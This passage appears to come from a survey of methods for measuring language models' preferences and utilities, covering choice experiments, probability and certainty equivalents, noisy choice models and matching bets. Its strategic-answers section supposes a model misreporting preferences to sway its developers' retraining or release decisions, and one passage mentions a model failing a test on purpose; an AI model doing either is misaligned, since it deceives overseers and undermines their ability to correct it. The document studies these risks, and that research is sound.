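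Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, extended the objection to experiments that ask for prices. In those experiments, people often choose one bet over another and then put a lower price on the bet they chose. Karni and Safra showed that people with transitive preferences can answer this way if they violate independence. According to Healy, many economists then concluded that the random-question procedure works only for subjects who satisfy expected utility theory.

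That conclusion would be a problem for experiments that test the independence axiom, because the answers would be trustworthy only if the subject already satisfied it.

### A weaker condition is enough

The calculation in Holt's example depends on reduction. The subject multiplied out the two stages, the draw of the question and the flip of the coin, and judged the final probabilities. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, treat the draw differently. They regard the question drawn as a state, and the subject's list of answers as an act:

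| Answers | Question 1 drawn | Question 2 drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | L | $2 |
| False | $1 | $2 |

The truthful answers give something the subject ranks higher in one state and the same thing in the other. Azrieli and colleagues assume only that the subject prefers an act that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This is a slightly stricter form of the monotonicity axiom in the textbook version of Anscombe and Aumann's theory. With n questions, a truthful subject gets the best available option whichever question is drawn, and a false answer leads to a worse option in exactly one state. The argument doesn't use the probabilities of the draws, so it holds even if the subject gives them the wrong weights.

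Azrieli and colleagues also prove that if a researcher assumes nothing beyond monotonicity, carrying out the answer to one question picked at random is essentially the only scheme that makes truthful answers best.

Their result is consistent with Holt's example, because the subject in that example violates monotonicity. Monotonicity and reduction together imply independence, so a subject who violates independence must violate at least one of them. The procedure works for subjects who violate reduction but can fail for those who satisfy it.

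Healy cites an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007) as a sign that few people cause this trouble. Halevy asked people to value bets on four urns, one with known contents, one with unknown contents, and two whose contents depended on an earlier draw. Only 1% both valued the two-stage bets as reduction requires and valued the known and unknown urns differently. This evidence is indirect because Halevy was testing attitudes to ambiguity. Healy also questions whether Halevy's payment method gave people reason to answer truthfully.

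We can't assume these percentages apply to language models. A model that is good at arithmetic may well multiply the probabilities of the stages, and if it also weights probabilities incorrectly, it would be the kind of chooser Holt described. A direct test would be inexpensive. Healy recommends showing every subject the same questions, but telling one group that only question 1 counts and the other that a random draw will decide which question counts. If the two groups answer question 1 differently, the procedure has distorted the answers. Asking one group question 1 alone would be a worse comparison, because seeing question 2 might change how people interpret question 1.

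### Asking each question in a separate conversation

A researcher can't make a person forget earlier questions, but can ask a language model each question in a new conversation, which has no record of the others. The model has no other answers to combine with the present one, so Holt's problem doesn't arise. If the researcher carries out the model's choice every time, each conversation is an experiment with a single question. Healy states that, without further assumptions about how subjects evaluate the payment scheme, only an experiment with one question can guarantee truthful answers.

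Keeping conversations separate also removes the hot man's problem. A model that has spent an hour alphabetizing words in one conversation brings no fatigue, boredom or earnings into the next. So researchers can carry out every choice, as long as the tasks are short.

If the researcher carries out only one answer in a thousand and tells the model so, the stakes of each question shrink, and a model that takes the odds into account has little reason to choose carefully. Not telling the model the odds avoids this problem, but then the researcher has to rely on whatever the model assumes about them.

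The other difficulty is that the separate conversations run the same model. A model could reason that every copy facing this question will answer the same way, so its answer is in effect a policy for all of them. It might then randomize because it prefers, for variety, that some copies do A and others B. To an observer, this would look like indifference between A and B. The economists' argument treats the subject as one person with one list of answers, and it doesn't establish whether a thousand conversations with a model count as one subject or a thousand.

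### Twenty models that had to do the task they chose

Wang and colleagues ran the largest experiment with real consequences. They tested twenty models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The study has three parts. In one, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words. Three kinds of task were tedious (alphabetizing, converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). In another, the model picked which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora and the researchers generated the other 20. In the last, the model picked one of two professional assignments from GDPval, a collection of work tasks in 44 occupations.

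The order of the options had a very large effect on the models' choices. Wang and colleagues express preferences in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between assignments, being listed first gave an assignment a lead of 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 favored the second option by 639 points. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected, with an average bias of 101 points on the assignments, compared with 417 for the others. The researchers randomized the order and estimated the bias separately for each model, so the preference scores exclude it.

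Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same expected output length, so a preference for producing less text can't explain the difference. The gap was wider in more capable models.

The models had strong preferences over questions. The gap between a model's favorite and least favorite category was typically over 600 points, which means the model would choose the favorite about 97% of the time. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low with all twenty models, while requests to explain concepts ranked high. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome (−310 points), and avoided obscene questions even more (−463 points).

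Nearly every model's favorite category was what Wang and colleagues call "leisure". To create its questions, they let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that would lead to similar texts. A typical question asks what is so special about fungi. The preference is large, but its cause is uncertain. The leisure questions were the only ones among the 200 that a language model had written, and the study also found that models prefer well-written questions. Some of the preference may therefore come from the questions' style rather than their subject.

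Similar doubts apply to the other categories. Language models assigned the labels and agreed with one another only moderately on many of them. Wang and colleagues accept that an apparent preference for a category may really be for some feature that goes along with the label.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. On the Quora questions, the proportion of triples that violated transitivity by forming a cycle fell as capability rose (r = −0.67). Part of this trend comes from position bias, which can create cycles by itself. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. On the professional assignments, excluding those models left a correlation of only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with thirteen models.

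Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever caused it. But the cause matters for measuring preferences, because swapping the options can correct for position bias, while no similar correction exists for a ranking that is itself inconsistent. More capable models tended to have stronger preferences over both questions (r = 0.51) and assignments (r = 0.55). This trend is easier to interpret because the researchers removed position bias before calculating it.

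Mazeika and colleagues had already found, using imaginary outcomes, that models' preferences become stronger and more coherent as capability rises. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when models had to do the work, which is some reassurance about the method of asking about imaginary outcomes. It would be more reassuring if they had asked the same models the same questions with and without the work.

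### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

A model that really wants an outcome might be expected to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had set aside, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

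Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers promised the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking for one text and from the bottom third for the other. Three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

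The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. That is no better than chance. Several other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | First text wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs. dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to try hard vs. not told | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" vs. called "skilled" | 61.2% |
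| Harmful cause vs. no cause | 40.5% |

Essays written under the effort instruction were much better than the baseline, so the models weren't already doing their best, and the judges could notice when they improved. The preferred outcome gave no improvement over the same baseline. Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and that letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference.

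Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives. But the experiment never delivered the outcomes, and a model had little reason to expect that it would. It is hard to believe that a sponsor will save a thousand lives if an essay wins a competition. The expected benefit of extra effort is the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the chance that the offer is genuine and by the gap in utility. If the chance that the offer is genuine is close to zero, even a very strong preference gives a model little reason to write a better essay. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, one reader raises this problem, and the reply concedes that it is tricky to make the scenario realistic without hinting at the desired result.

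The results for harmful causes count against the simplest version of this explanation, because the models wrote worse texts for those causes even though the offers were equally artificial. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and mentioning a harmful cause may trigger that training whether or not the model believes the offer.

It is also unclear why a model would hold back effort. People save effort because it is tiring, so a reward can persuade them to spend more. If trying hard has no downside for a model and its training favors good work, it has no reason to write a worse essay for an outcome it ranks low.

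### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar result with a different method in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five models to compare 72 entities that a user might donate to. They ranked each model's preferences in two ways, by asking about all 2,556 pairs and by having the model put 36 of the entities in order. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or higher for every model.

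The rankings predicted what the models advised in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two entities to support, the correlation between preference and advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved entities they ranked lower. This affects users, who would not know that a ranking had influenced the advice or the refusal.

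The effects on the quality of work were small and inconsistent. The models answered reading-comprehension questions, and a donation to one of the entities depended on correct answers. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred. For one of these, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required tools and several steps, Slama and colleagues found no effect for any model, but they used only ten entities, so they could have missed a small effect.

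In both studies, a ranking measured from one set of choices predicted other choices or recommendations very well but barely predicted how well the model would perform. Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training for helpfulness may override the preferences whenever a user needs a task done well, or the preferences may be learned associations that are too shallow to guide behavior. If training is overriding them, the preferences could affect behavior where that training is weaker or the situation is ambiguous.

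*Value Leakage* (2026) found an effect on a different kind of effort, persistence. The researchers told models to send money to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. Every model made more attempts for recipients it said it liked. This need not contradict the other results. The model chooses after each error whether to try again, whereas writing a better paragraph involves no such choice. On this reading, preferences affect what models choose to do much more than how well they do it.

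Preferences don't always carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard one-off preference questions with choices in strategic games, where the result also depends on another player. Models gave more weight to the partner's payoff and to the environment in the one-off questions than in the games. A utility function measured in one setting therefore needs to be checked in the setting where it will be used.

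### Preferences that change with the persona

A language model can adopt many personas, and its preferences change with them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) measured choices between tasks in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. It tested them with no special instructions, which produces the usual helpful assistant, and with prompts that set up other personas. In Gemma, the utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so the two rankings were nearly unrelated rather than opposite.

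Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict the assistant's utilities. They then took the pattern of activity the probe had found, strengthened it on the words describing one task and weakened it on the words describing the other. Gemma went from choosing the first task about 1% of the time to about 99%. The same pattern controlled the choices of six other personas, although the probe was trained only on the assistant. The probe also predicted some of the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24.

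The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism for rating options but rate them differently. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences behind all the personas and found no clear sign of one, but Slama and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept similar values under many persona prompts. The results may differ because of how far the personas are from the assistant, since few prompts ask for an evil character.

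A measured preference ranking depends on both the model and its instructions. If an experiment uses one set of instructions for sure outcomes and another for lotteries, an apparent violation of expected utility theory may only reflect a change of persona. Keeping the instructions fixed avoids this, but the results then hold only for that persona.

### Strategic answers

The random-question procedure rewards truthful answers only if the questions don't depend on earlier answers. Adaptive experiments, which choose each question based on the last answer, save a lot of time but lose this protection. Healy gives a simple example in which a subject who ranks A above B above C picks one of the three, then picks between the remaining two. The truthful answers are A and then B. But the subject can also pick B first and A second, and does better this way if the second answer is more likely to count.

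Echenique and Prasad analyze the more common case of a search for the point at which a subject is indifferent. Their example uses money, but the problem is the same with tasks. Suppose a researcher offers Low a choice between B for certain and a 10% chance of A, with C otherwise. The researcher raises the chance to 20%, 30% and so on, stops as soon as Low takes the gamble, and carries out one of Low's answers at random. Since B is worth 0.2 to Low, a truthful Low takes the gamble at 30%. Its three answers are worth 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.23. If Low instead holds out until the chance reaches 100%, nine of its ten answers are worth 0.2 and the last is worth 1, an average of 0.28.

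Low therefore does best by refusing every gamble until A is certain. The researcher would conclude that B is worth at least 0.9 to Low, when it is actually worth 0.2. High, for which B is worth 0.9, could give the same answers.

The researcher can solve this by fixing the list of ten questions in advance and drawing from all ten, including those that never needed to be asked. If Low takes the gamble at 30%, the researcher assumes it would also take every better one. Low then averages 0.56 over the whole list by answering truthfully, against 0.28 by holding out. Healy recommends this approach for adaptive experiments generally. Echenique and Prasad show that in their version with money, under fairly mild assumptions, the researcher can also infer the true value from the strategic answer. That correction fails in the example with tasks because High and Low stop at the same point.

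A model can exploit an adaptive experiment only if it knows how the experiment works and remembers its earlier answers. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents most such exploitation. But a model's developers could also use its answers to decide how to retrain it, whether to release it or which tasks to give it. A model that cared about those decisions might falsely report the preferences its developers hope to find. The random-question procedure doesn't prevent this, because the model would benefit from the developers' decisions rather than from the answer that the researcher carries out.

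Real consequences at least give a model something to lose by misreporting its preferences. If it prefers A but says B and then has to do B, it loses the difference in utility between them. It would still lie if it expected to gain more than that from misleading the researcher, and for a short task the loss may be small. Wang and colleagues argue that a model has to do the task whether or not it suspects a test, and that it is far from obvious which answer the researchers would consider right.

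No experiment described here was designed to catch strategic answers. Slama and colleagues say that they did not look for strategic concealment, and they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Researchers could test for it by telling the model in some conversations that its developers will use the answers for retraining, and in others that they will not, while keeping the tasks the same. A probe like the one that Gilg and colleagues trained would not by itself reveal strategic answers, even though it measures internal activity directly. They trained it to predict the model's choices, so if those choices were strategic, the probe would have learned to predict the strategy.

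## Measuring how much one outcome is preferred to another

With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, B's utility equals its probability equivalent, so a researcher can find it by changing the odds of a gamble between A and C until the model no longer cares whether it gets the gamble or B. The steps are:

1. Choose a best outcome A and a worst outcome C, and check with ordinary choices that the model ranks the other outcomes between them.
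2. Offer B for certain against a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Ask in both orders, each time in a new conversation.
3. Raise p if the model takes B, and lower it if the model takes the gamble.
4. Find the p at which the model takes the gamble half the time. That p is u(B).

There are two common ways to vary p. Bisection starts at 0.5 and halves the remaining range after each answer, so seven answers locate u(B) to within 0.01 if the model never makes a mistake. A fixed list, such as 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, takes more questions and gives a coarser result. But its questions don't depend on earlier answers, so one odd answer distorts the estimate less.

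The procedure relies on continuity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models on the axioms of expected utility, states continuity as the existence of such a p. If a model picks B even over a 99.9% chance of A, bisection will still return a number close to 1. Either the model values B almost as much as A, or it won't risk C at any odds. Replacing C with a milder outcome helps separate these explanations, because a model that was only avoiding C should now accept some gambles. A milder C also spreads out the utilities of the other outcomes. If C is a catastrophe, ordinary tasks may all have utilities between 0.98 and 1, and telling them apart requires a model that responds to probability differences of a fraction of a percentage point.

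### Reading a utility off noisy answers

People do not always make the same choice when they face the same options again, as Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, observed. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between lotteries are about 75–85% consistent. With answers like these, there is no single p at which the chooser switches from B to the gamble. Suppose a researcher offers a language model five gambles, 20 times each, with these results:

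| Chance of A | Gamble chosen | Odds of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 9 to 1 |

The gamble's expected utility is p, so the noisy choice model becomes

P(gamble) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(p − u(B))))

and the natural logarithm of the odds is k(p − u(B)). The odds are even at p = 0.7, so u(B) = 0.7. Each extra 0.1 triples the odds, so 0.1k = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and k is about 11.

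Real answers wouldn't fit the curve this neatly, so researchers usually estimate u(B) and k by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. With 100 answers, the standard error is about 0.023 for u(B) and about 2 for k. The researcher therefore knows u(B) to within about 0.05, but k could easily be anywhere from 7 to 15.

Bisection does badly with the same model. At p = 0.5 the model wrongly takes the gamble 10% of the time, and the search then never tests a probability above 0.5. If the model answers correctly, the next question is at p = 0.75, where it wrongly takes B 37% of the time. The first two questions therefore have a 43% chance of ruling out the true value. A sensible compromise is to locate the true value roughly by bisection, repeating each question several times, and then to ask a fixed list of questions around that estimate.

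Many current models have the opposite problem, because they switch abruptly from B to the gamble as p rises. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves like this one to nine models' choices between gambles and sure amounts. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several settings, but the others rarely or never did. If a model always takes B when p is 0.6 or less and always takes the gamble when p is 0.7 or more, we learn that u(B) is between 0.6 and 0.7 and that k is large, but not how large. Repeating the same choices won't narrow these estimates, but testing values of p between 0.6 and 0.7 will.

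A refusal gives the researcher no data to fit. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question in which it was deciding about its own tokens, even when the tokens had no further use, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Claude Opus 5 refused none of those questions.

### Certainty equivalents and price lists

A researcher can also keep the gamble fixed and vary the sure outcome. The sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. In one experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (and otherwise nothing) and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and asked each question 50 times. The average certainty equivalent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 7.57 tokens. If u(0 tokens) = 0 and u(20 tokens) = 1, the gamble has a utility of 0.5, and so do 7.57 tokens.

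For GPT-5.6 the figure was 9.49. A model that compares options by their average number of tokens prefers the gamble to a sure nine tokens and is indifferent at ten. If it chooses the sure amount when indifferent, the fitted curve puts the switch at 9.5.

A price list is a set of questions in which one option improves step by step. It can measure a certainty equivalent by varying the sure amount, or a probability equivalent by varying the odds. Some experimenters show people the whole list and ask where they would switch. Mikaelson and colleagues present each row as a separate decision so that the model can't use the range of amounts as a guide. The rows need not involve money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* includes price lists for environmental outcomes, one of which uses the retirement of EU emission permits.

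Probability equivalents have an advantage when the outcomes are not money. A certainty equivalent requires an outcome that can be varied in small steps. The number of words to alphabetize would work, but there is no obvious way to offer slightly more or less of "explaining a scientific concept". A probability equivalent needs only three outcomes of any kind, because the researcher adjusts the odds rather than the outcomes.

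Amounts can also be averaged, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models tend to calculate each option's expected amount and pick the larger one. In one scenario, an AI system could be sure of making 34 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash worked out that the gamble averages 45 and took it. Its choice shows how it handles numbers, but is little evidence of how much it values autonomy, if it values it at all. This problem doesn't arise with tasks A, B and C, which have no amounts to average.

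Claude Opus 5 turned down the same gamble when the sure option was only 14 decisions. It explained that the bad result came from errors in the oversight framework, which suggested that the framework was unreliable. Whether or not that was its real reason, a gamble should not come with a story that makes one option look suspicious. A die or a random number generator is a better source of chance.

An advantage of certainty equivalents is that the researcher can use a coin flip every time, so the results depend on how the model weights only one probability, although that weight may be wrong too. Probability equivalents depend on how the model weights many different probabilities, and Blavatskyy notes that they are biased if the chooser gives probabilities the wrong weight. For example, a chooser that treats a 75% chance as if it were 55% will accept a 75% chance of A in exchange for an outcome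 worth 0.55, and the researcher will record that outcome's value as 0.75.

One certainty equivalent gives only one point on the utility curve. To get the next point, the researcher offers a coin flip between the best amount and the amount just found. The certainty equivalent of this flip has utility 0.75. An error in the first answer then affects all the later ones. A curve measured with small amounts may also fail to hold for large ones. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted about 5% less than a gamble's expected value when that value was $10 and about 15% less when it was $10 million. Expected utility theory allows this difference.

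The two methods should agree. If $40 is the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $100 or nothing, then the probability equivalent of $40 between $0 and $100 must be 50%. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) asked people for one kind of equivalent and later for the matching one. According to Blavatskyy, they found systematic discrepancies. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* reports that people generally seem more willing to take risks when researchers measure certainty equivalents. *Bias in Utility Assessments* adds that the bias depends on the probability in the gamble, and that showing people a starting number can change the bias's size and even its direction. The first p in a bisection could have the same effect if the model sees all the questions in one conversation.

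### Checking the scale by chaining

Researchers can also check probability equivalents against each other. If gambles between A and C give u(B) = 0.7 and, for a fourth outcome D, u(D) = 0.35, they can offer the model a choice between D for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability q and C otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7q, so the model should be indifferent when 0.7q = 0.35, or q = 0.5.

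Suppose the answer is 0.65 instead. This implies that u(D) = 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, while the direct measurement gave 0.35. If the researcher asked 100 questions for each of the three measurements, with noise like that in the table, the standard error of the difference is about 0.034. The gap of 0.105 is about three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible cause is a preference for certainty. Suppose the model adds 0.16 to the value of any sure option, and the true utilities are 0.54 for B and 0.19 for D. In the first two measurements, B and D appear to be worth 0.70 and 0.35. In the third, D for certain counts as 0.35 but the gamble is worth only 0.54q, so q has to reach about 0.65. These values match the answers in the example. Without the third measurement, the researcher would have no sign that both measured utilities were too high.

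Chaining is sometimes the only way to measure an outcome, for instance when A and C are so far apart that a model can't distinguish the relevant odds. But it requires multiplying the estimates together, so errors build up along the chain. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), a study of people, points out that a chain gives one number for each outcome without showing how uncertain it is, and instead fits a noisy choice model to all of a participant's gambles at once. The same approach would work for B and D, because the fit is visibly poor if no pair of utilities explains all three sets of answers.

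### Asking for the number directly

Asking the model outright for its probability equivalent would be quicker. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) proposed the mechanism economists generally use to reward a truthful answer. In the version described in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991), a person owns a gamble and states the lowest price they would accept for it. A random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells the gamble for the amount offered. Otherwise, they play the gamble.

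For a probability equivalent, the model starts with B and states r, the lowest chance of A for which it would give up B. A computer draws a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If x is at least r, the model gets A with probability x and C otherwise. If x is below r, it keeps B.

The best report is r = u(B), because r affects only whether the trade happens, not its terms. Suppose u(B) = 0.7. If the model reports 0.5, the result changes only when x falls between 0.5 and 0.7, which happens 20% of the time. The model then gets a gamble worth 0.6 on average instead of B, so it loses 0.1 on average. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. In general, the expected loss is (r − u(B))²/2, so it is also 0.02 for a report of 0.9, but only 0.005 for a report of 0.6.

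This incentive is very weak. In a direct choice between B and a 50% chance of A, the wrong answer lowers expected utility by 0.2, ten times as much as the misreport does. With k = 11, the model gets the direct choice right 90% of the time. If the same noise applied to a choice between reporting 0.7 and reporting 0.5, it would pick the truthful report only 55% of the time.

People do poorly with this mechanism even when they know exactly what they are selling. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, gave 150 people a virtual object that they could cash in for either 60 or 30 units of experimental money, depending on the group. Only 13% of the 60-unit group and 5% of the 30-unit group named a price that maximized their earnings. Most asked for too much. The average price was still higher for the more valuable object, 73 against 54, so the mechanism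 may be good enough for comparing outcomes even if the individual prices are wrong. People who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to name the best price, which suggests many of the others had misunderstood the rules.

A similar test would show whether a language model understands the mechanism. The researcher replaces B with a lottery that gives a 60% chance of A and otherwise gives C, then asks for the lowest chance of A that the model would accept in exchange. The right answer is 60%, because no other report gives a higher overall chance of A. This holds even for a model that violates independence, as long as it prefers A to C.

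With three outcomes, truthful reporting depends on the chooser satisfying independence, because the draw of x turns every report into a mixture of B and various gambles. Karni and Safra proved in 1987 that experiments of this type can recover the certainty equivalents of lotteries if and only if the chooser's preferences are linear in the probabilities, as they are under expected utility. According to Loomes and colleagues, this result covers choosers who satisfy reduction and have complete, transitive preferences. If such a chooser violates independence, the prices it does best to state will rank some pair of lotteries differently from its preferences. They also describe an example by Uzi Segal in which the mechanism fails for a chooser who violates reduction.

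The failure can be large even when the object is a sure outcome. Suppose a chooser with rank-dependent utility squares every probability, so that a 70% chance counts as 49%. If u(B) = 0.49, this chooser is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A. But if it multiplies the probabilities across the stages of the mechanism, its best report is about 0.97. A report of 0.7 leaves a 4.5% chance of C, and the 95.5% chance of A or B counts as only 91% when squared. A report of 0.97 avoids most of that loss by making B nearly certain.

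The mechanism saves time with people, who can't sit through hundreds of questions. Direct choices are usually better for language models, because a model can answer hundreds of questions in separate conversations and each choice has more at stake than a stated number.

### Utilities fitted to choices between sure outcomes

Most researchers who measure utilities in language models ask the models to choose between many pairs of sure outcomes, not lotteries. They then find the utilities with which a noisy choice model best reproduces the answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this for 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm that repeatedly picks the pairs whose answers are likely to be most informative.

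The spacing of these utilities comes entirely from the assumed noise. In effect, the method treats confidence in a choice as strength of preference.

Sometimes that is justified. In the example with five gambles, each additional tenth of the utility scale tripled the odds of choosing the better option. If choices between sure outcomes are equally noisy, the model should choose A over B, a gap of 0.3, with odds of 27 to 1, and B over C, a gap of 0.7, with odds of 2,187 to 1. The logarithms of these odds are in the ratio 3 to 7, which again gives u(B) = 0.7.

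Suppose the description of C is vague, and the model chooses B over C with odds of only 9 to 1. The logarithms of the two odds are then in the ratio 3 to 2, so u(B) is 0.4. The fit can just as easily overstate a gap. A model that dislikes alphabetizing might choose to alphabetize 20 words rather than 21 every time because the comparison is so simple, and the fit would then put a large gap between two nearly identical tasks.

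Mazeika and colleagues' Gaussian model partly deals with vague descriptions, because it gives each outcome its own variance. The fit can give C a high variance without moving it closer to B. But separate variances don't help with the alphabetizing tasks, where the confidence comes from the pair rather than from either task alone, since either task might be hard to compare with writing a poem.

The estimated utilities also depend on the assumed shape of the noise, especially when choices are one-sided. If we convert odds of 27 to 1 and 2,187 to 1 into utilities with a Gaussian curve of constant variance, u(B) is 0.65. Twenty repetitions are also too few to estimate odds of 2,187 to 1. Large sets of outcomes reduce this problem, because the fit can add up many small gaps between B and C. Lotteries solve it more directly, because we can adjust the lottery's odds until the gap disappears.

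Predicting which of two outcomes a model will pick requires only their order. The fitted utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted new choices very well, but this doesn't show that the spacing between them is right. A better test is to predict how often the model will choose each outcome.

The noise-based and lottery-based scales should agree if the model values lotteries at their expected utility and its errors have the same typical size in every question. Chen and Liu assume both. In their model, the chooser adds a random error to the expected utility of each lottery and picks the lottery with the higher total. They estimate the utilities and the size of the error together by maximum likelihood. With k = 11, the error has a scale of 1/11, or about 0.09 on a utility range from 0 to 1. They also assume that utility rises with the amount of money at a decreasing rate.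 This makes the estimates more precise, but no similar assumption applies to a list of unrelated tasks.

The assumption of equal noise is doubtful for language models. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in some settings and abruptly in others, and Buchanan and Foster found that the strength of models' preferences is less stable than their order. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that in more capable models, the fitted utility of a lottery is closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as it should be if the scales agree.

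A researcher can test whether the two scales agree by asking one model both kinds of question about the same outcomes. The researcher then fits a single set of utilities to all the answers, with one k for choices between sure outcomes and another for choices that involve gambles. If this fits much worse than two separate sets of utilities, the scales disagree. A difference in k alone doesn't show disagreement, because it means only that the model answers one kind of question more steadily than the other.

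## Separating beliefs from preferences with uncertain acts

A gamble with stated odds shows how much a model values the outcomes, but its choice in a bet on the weather also depends on how likely it thinks rain is. Suppose u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and the model turns down a guaranteed B to take the bet "A if it stays dry, C if it rains". It might put the chance of dry weather at 0.3 and value B at 0.2, or put the chance at 0.7 and value B at 0.6.

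Anyone who wants to change a model's behavior needs to know whether the behavior comes from the model's beliefs or its preferences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The assistant might be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it might prefer not to bother the patient. More accurate probabilities would correct the overconfidence but wouldn't make the assistant more willing to bother people.

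### Matching a bet with a known chance

Anscombe and Aumann's lotteries separate beliefs from utilities. The researcher offers the bet on dry weather against a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and varies p. Both options lead to A or C, so the model is indifferent when

P(dry)u(A) + (1 − P(dry))u(C) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)u(C)

If the model prefers A to C, this holds only when p = P(dry), whatever the two utilities are. Economists call this p the matching probability. As with a probability equivalent, the researcher looks for the p at which repeated answers split evenly. If the model takes the lottery 5 times out of 20 at p = 0.6, 10 times at 0.7 and 15 times at 0.8, its probability of dry weather is 0.7. The bet is then worth 0.7, so if the model originally chose it over B, it must value B at less than 0.7.

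The researcher can check the result by changing the prizes. A bet that gives B if it stays dry and C if it rains should also match a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C. Prizes that are far apart in value work better, because the answers will be much noisier if B is barely better than C. A bet that gives the better prize only if it rains should match a 30% chance of that prize. If the matching probabilities for the dry and rain bets add up to less than 1, the model may be avoiding bets with unknown odds, and neither number is a reliable measure of its belief.

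A model that distorts probabilities can still give the right match if it distorts its own beliefs in the same way. If it treats 70% as 55% whether the 70% comes from the prompt or from its own beliefs, both options lose the same amount of value. The method fails if the model distorts only the chances stated in the prompt.

The event also has to be outside the model's control. If a bet gives the model A when it fails a coding test, a model that wants A can fail on purpose. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) discusses this problem, which economists call moral hazard, and a harder one that arises even when the chooser can't influence the event.

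### Utilities that depend on the state

The matching method assumes that A's advantage over C is the same in every state. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.7 to dry weather and 0.3 to rain, and values A at 1 in either case. A second model assigns each a probability of 0.5, but values A at 1.4 in dry weather and 0.6 in rain. Both models value C at 0.

| Option | Beliefs 0.7 and 0.3 | Beliefs 0.5 and 0.5 |
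|---|---|---|
| A if dry, C if rain | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 |
| A if rain, C if dry | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
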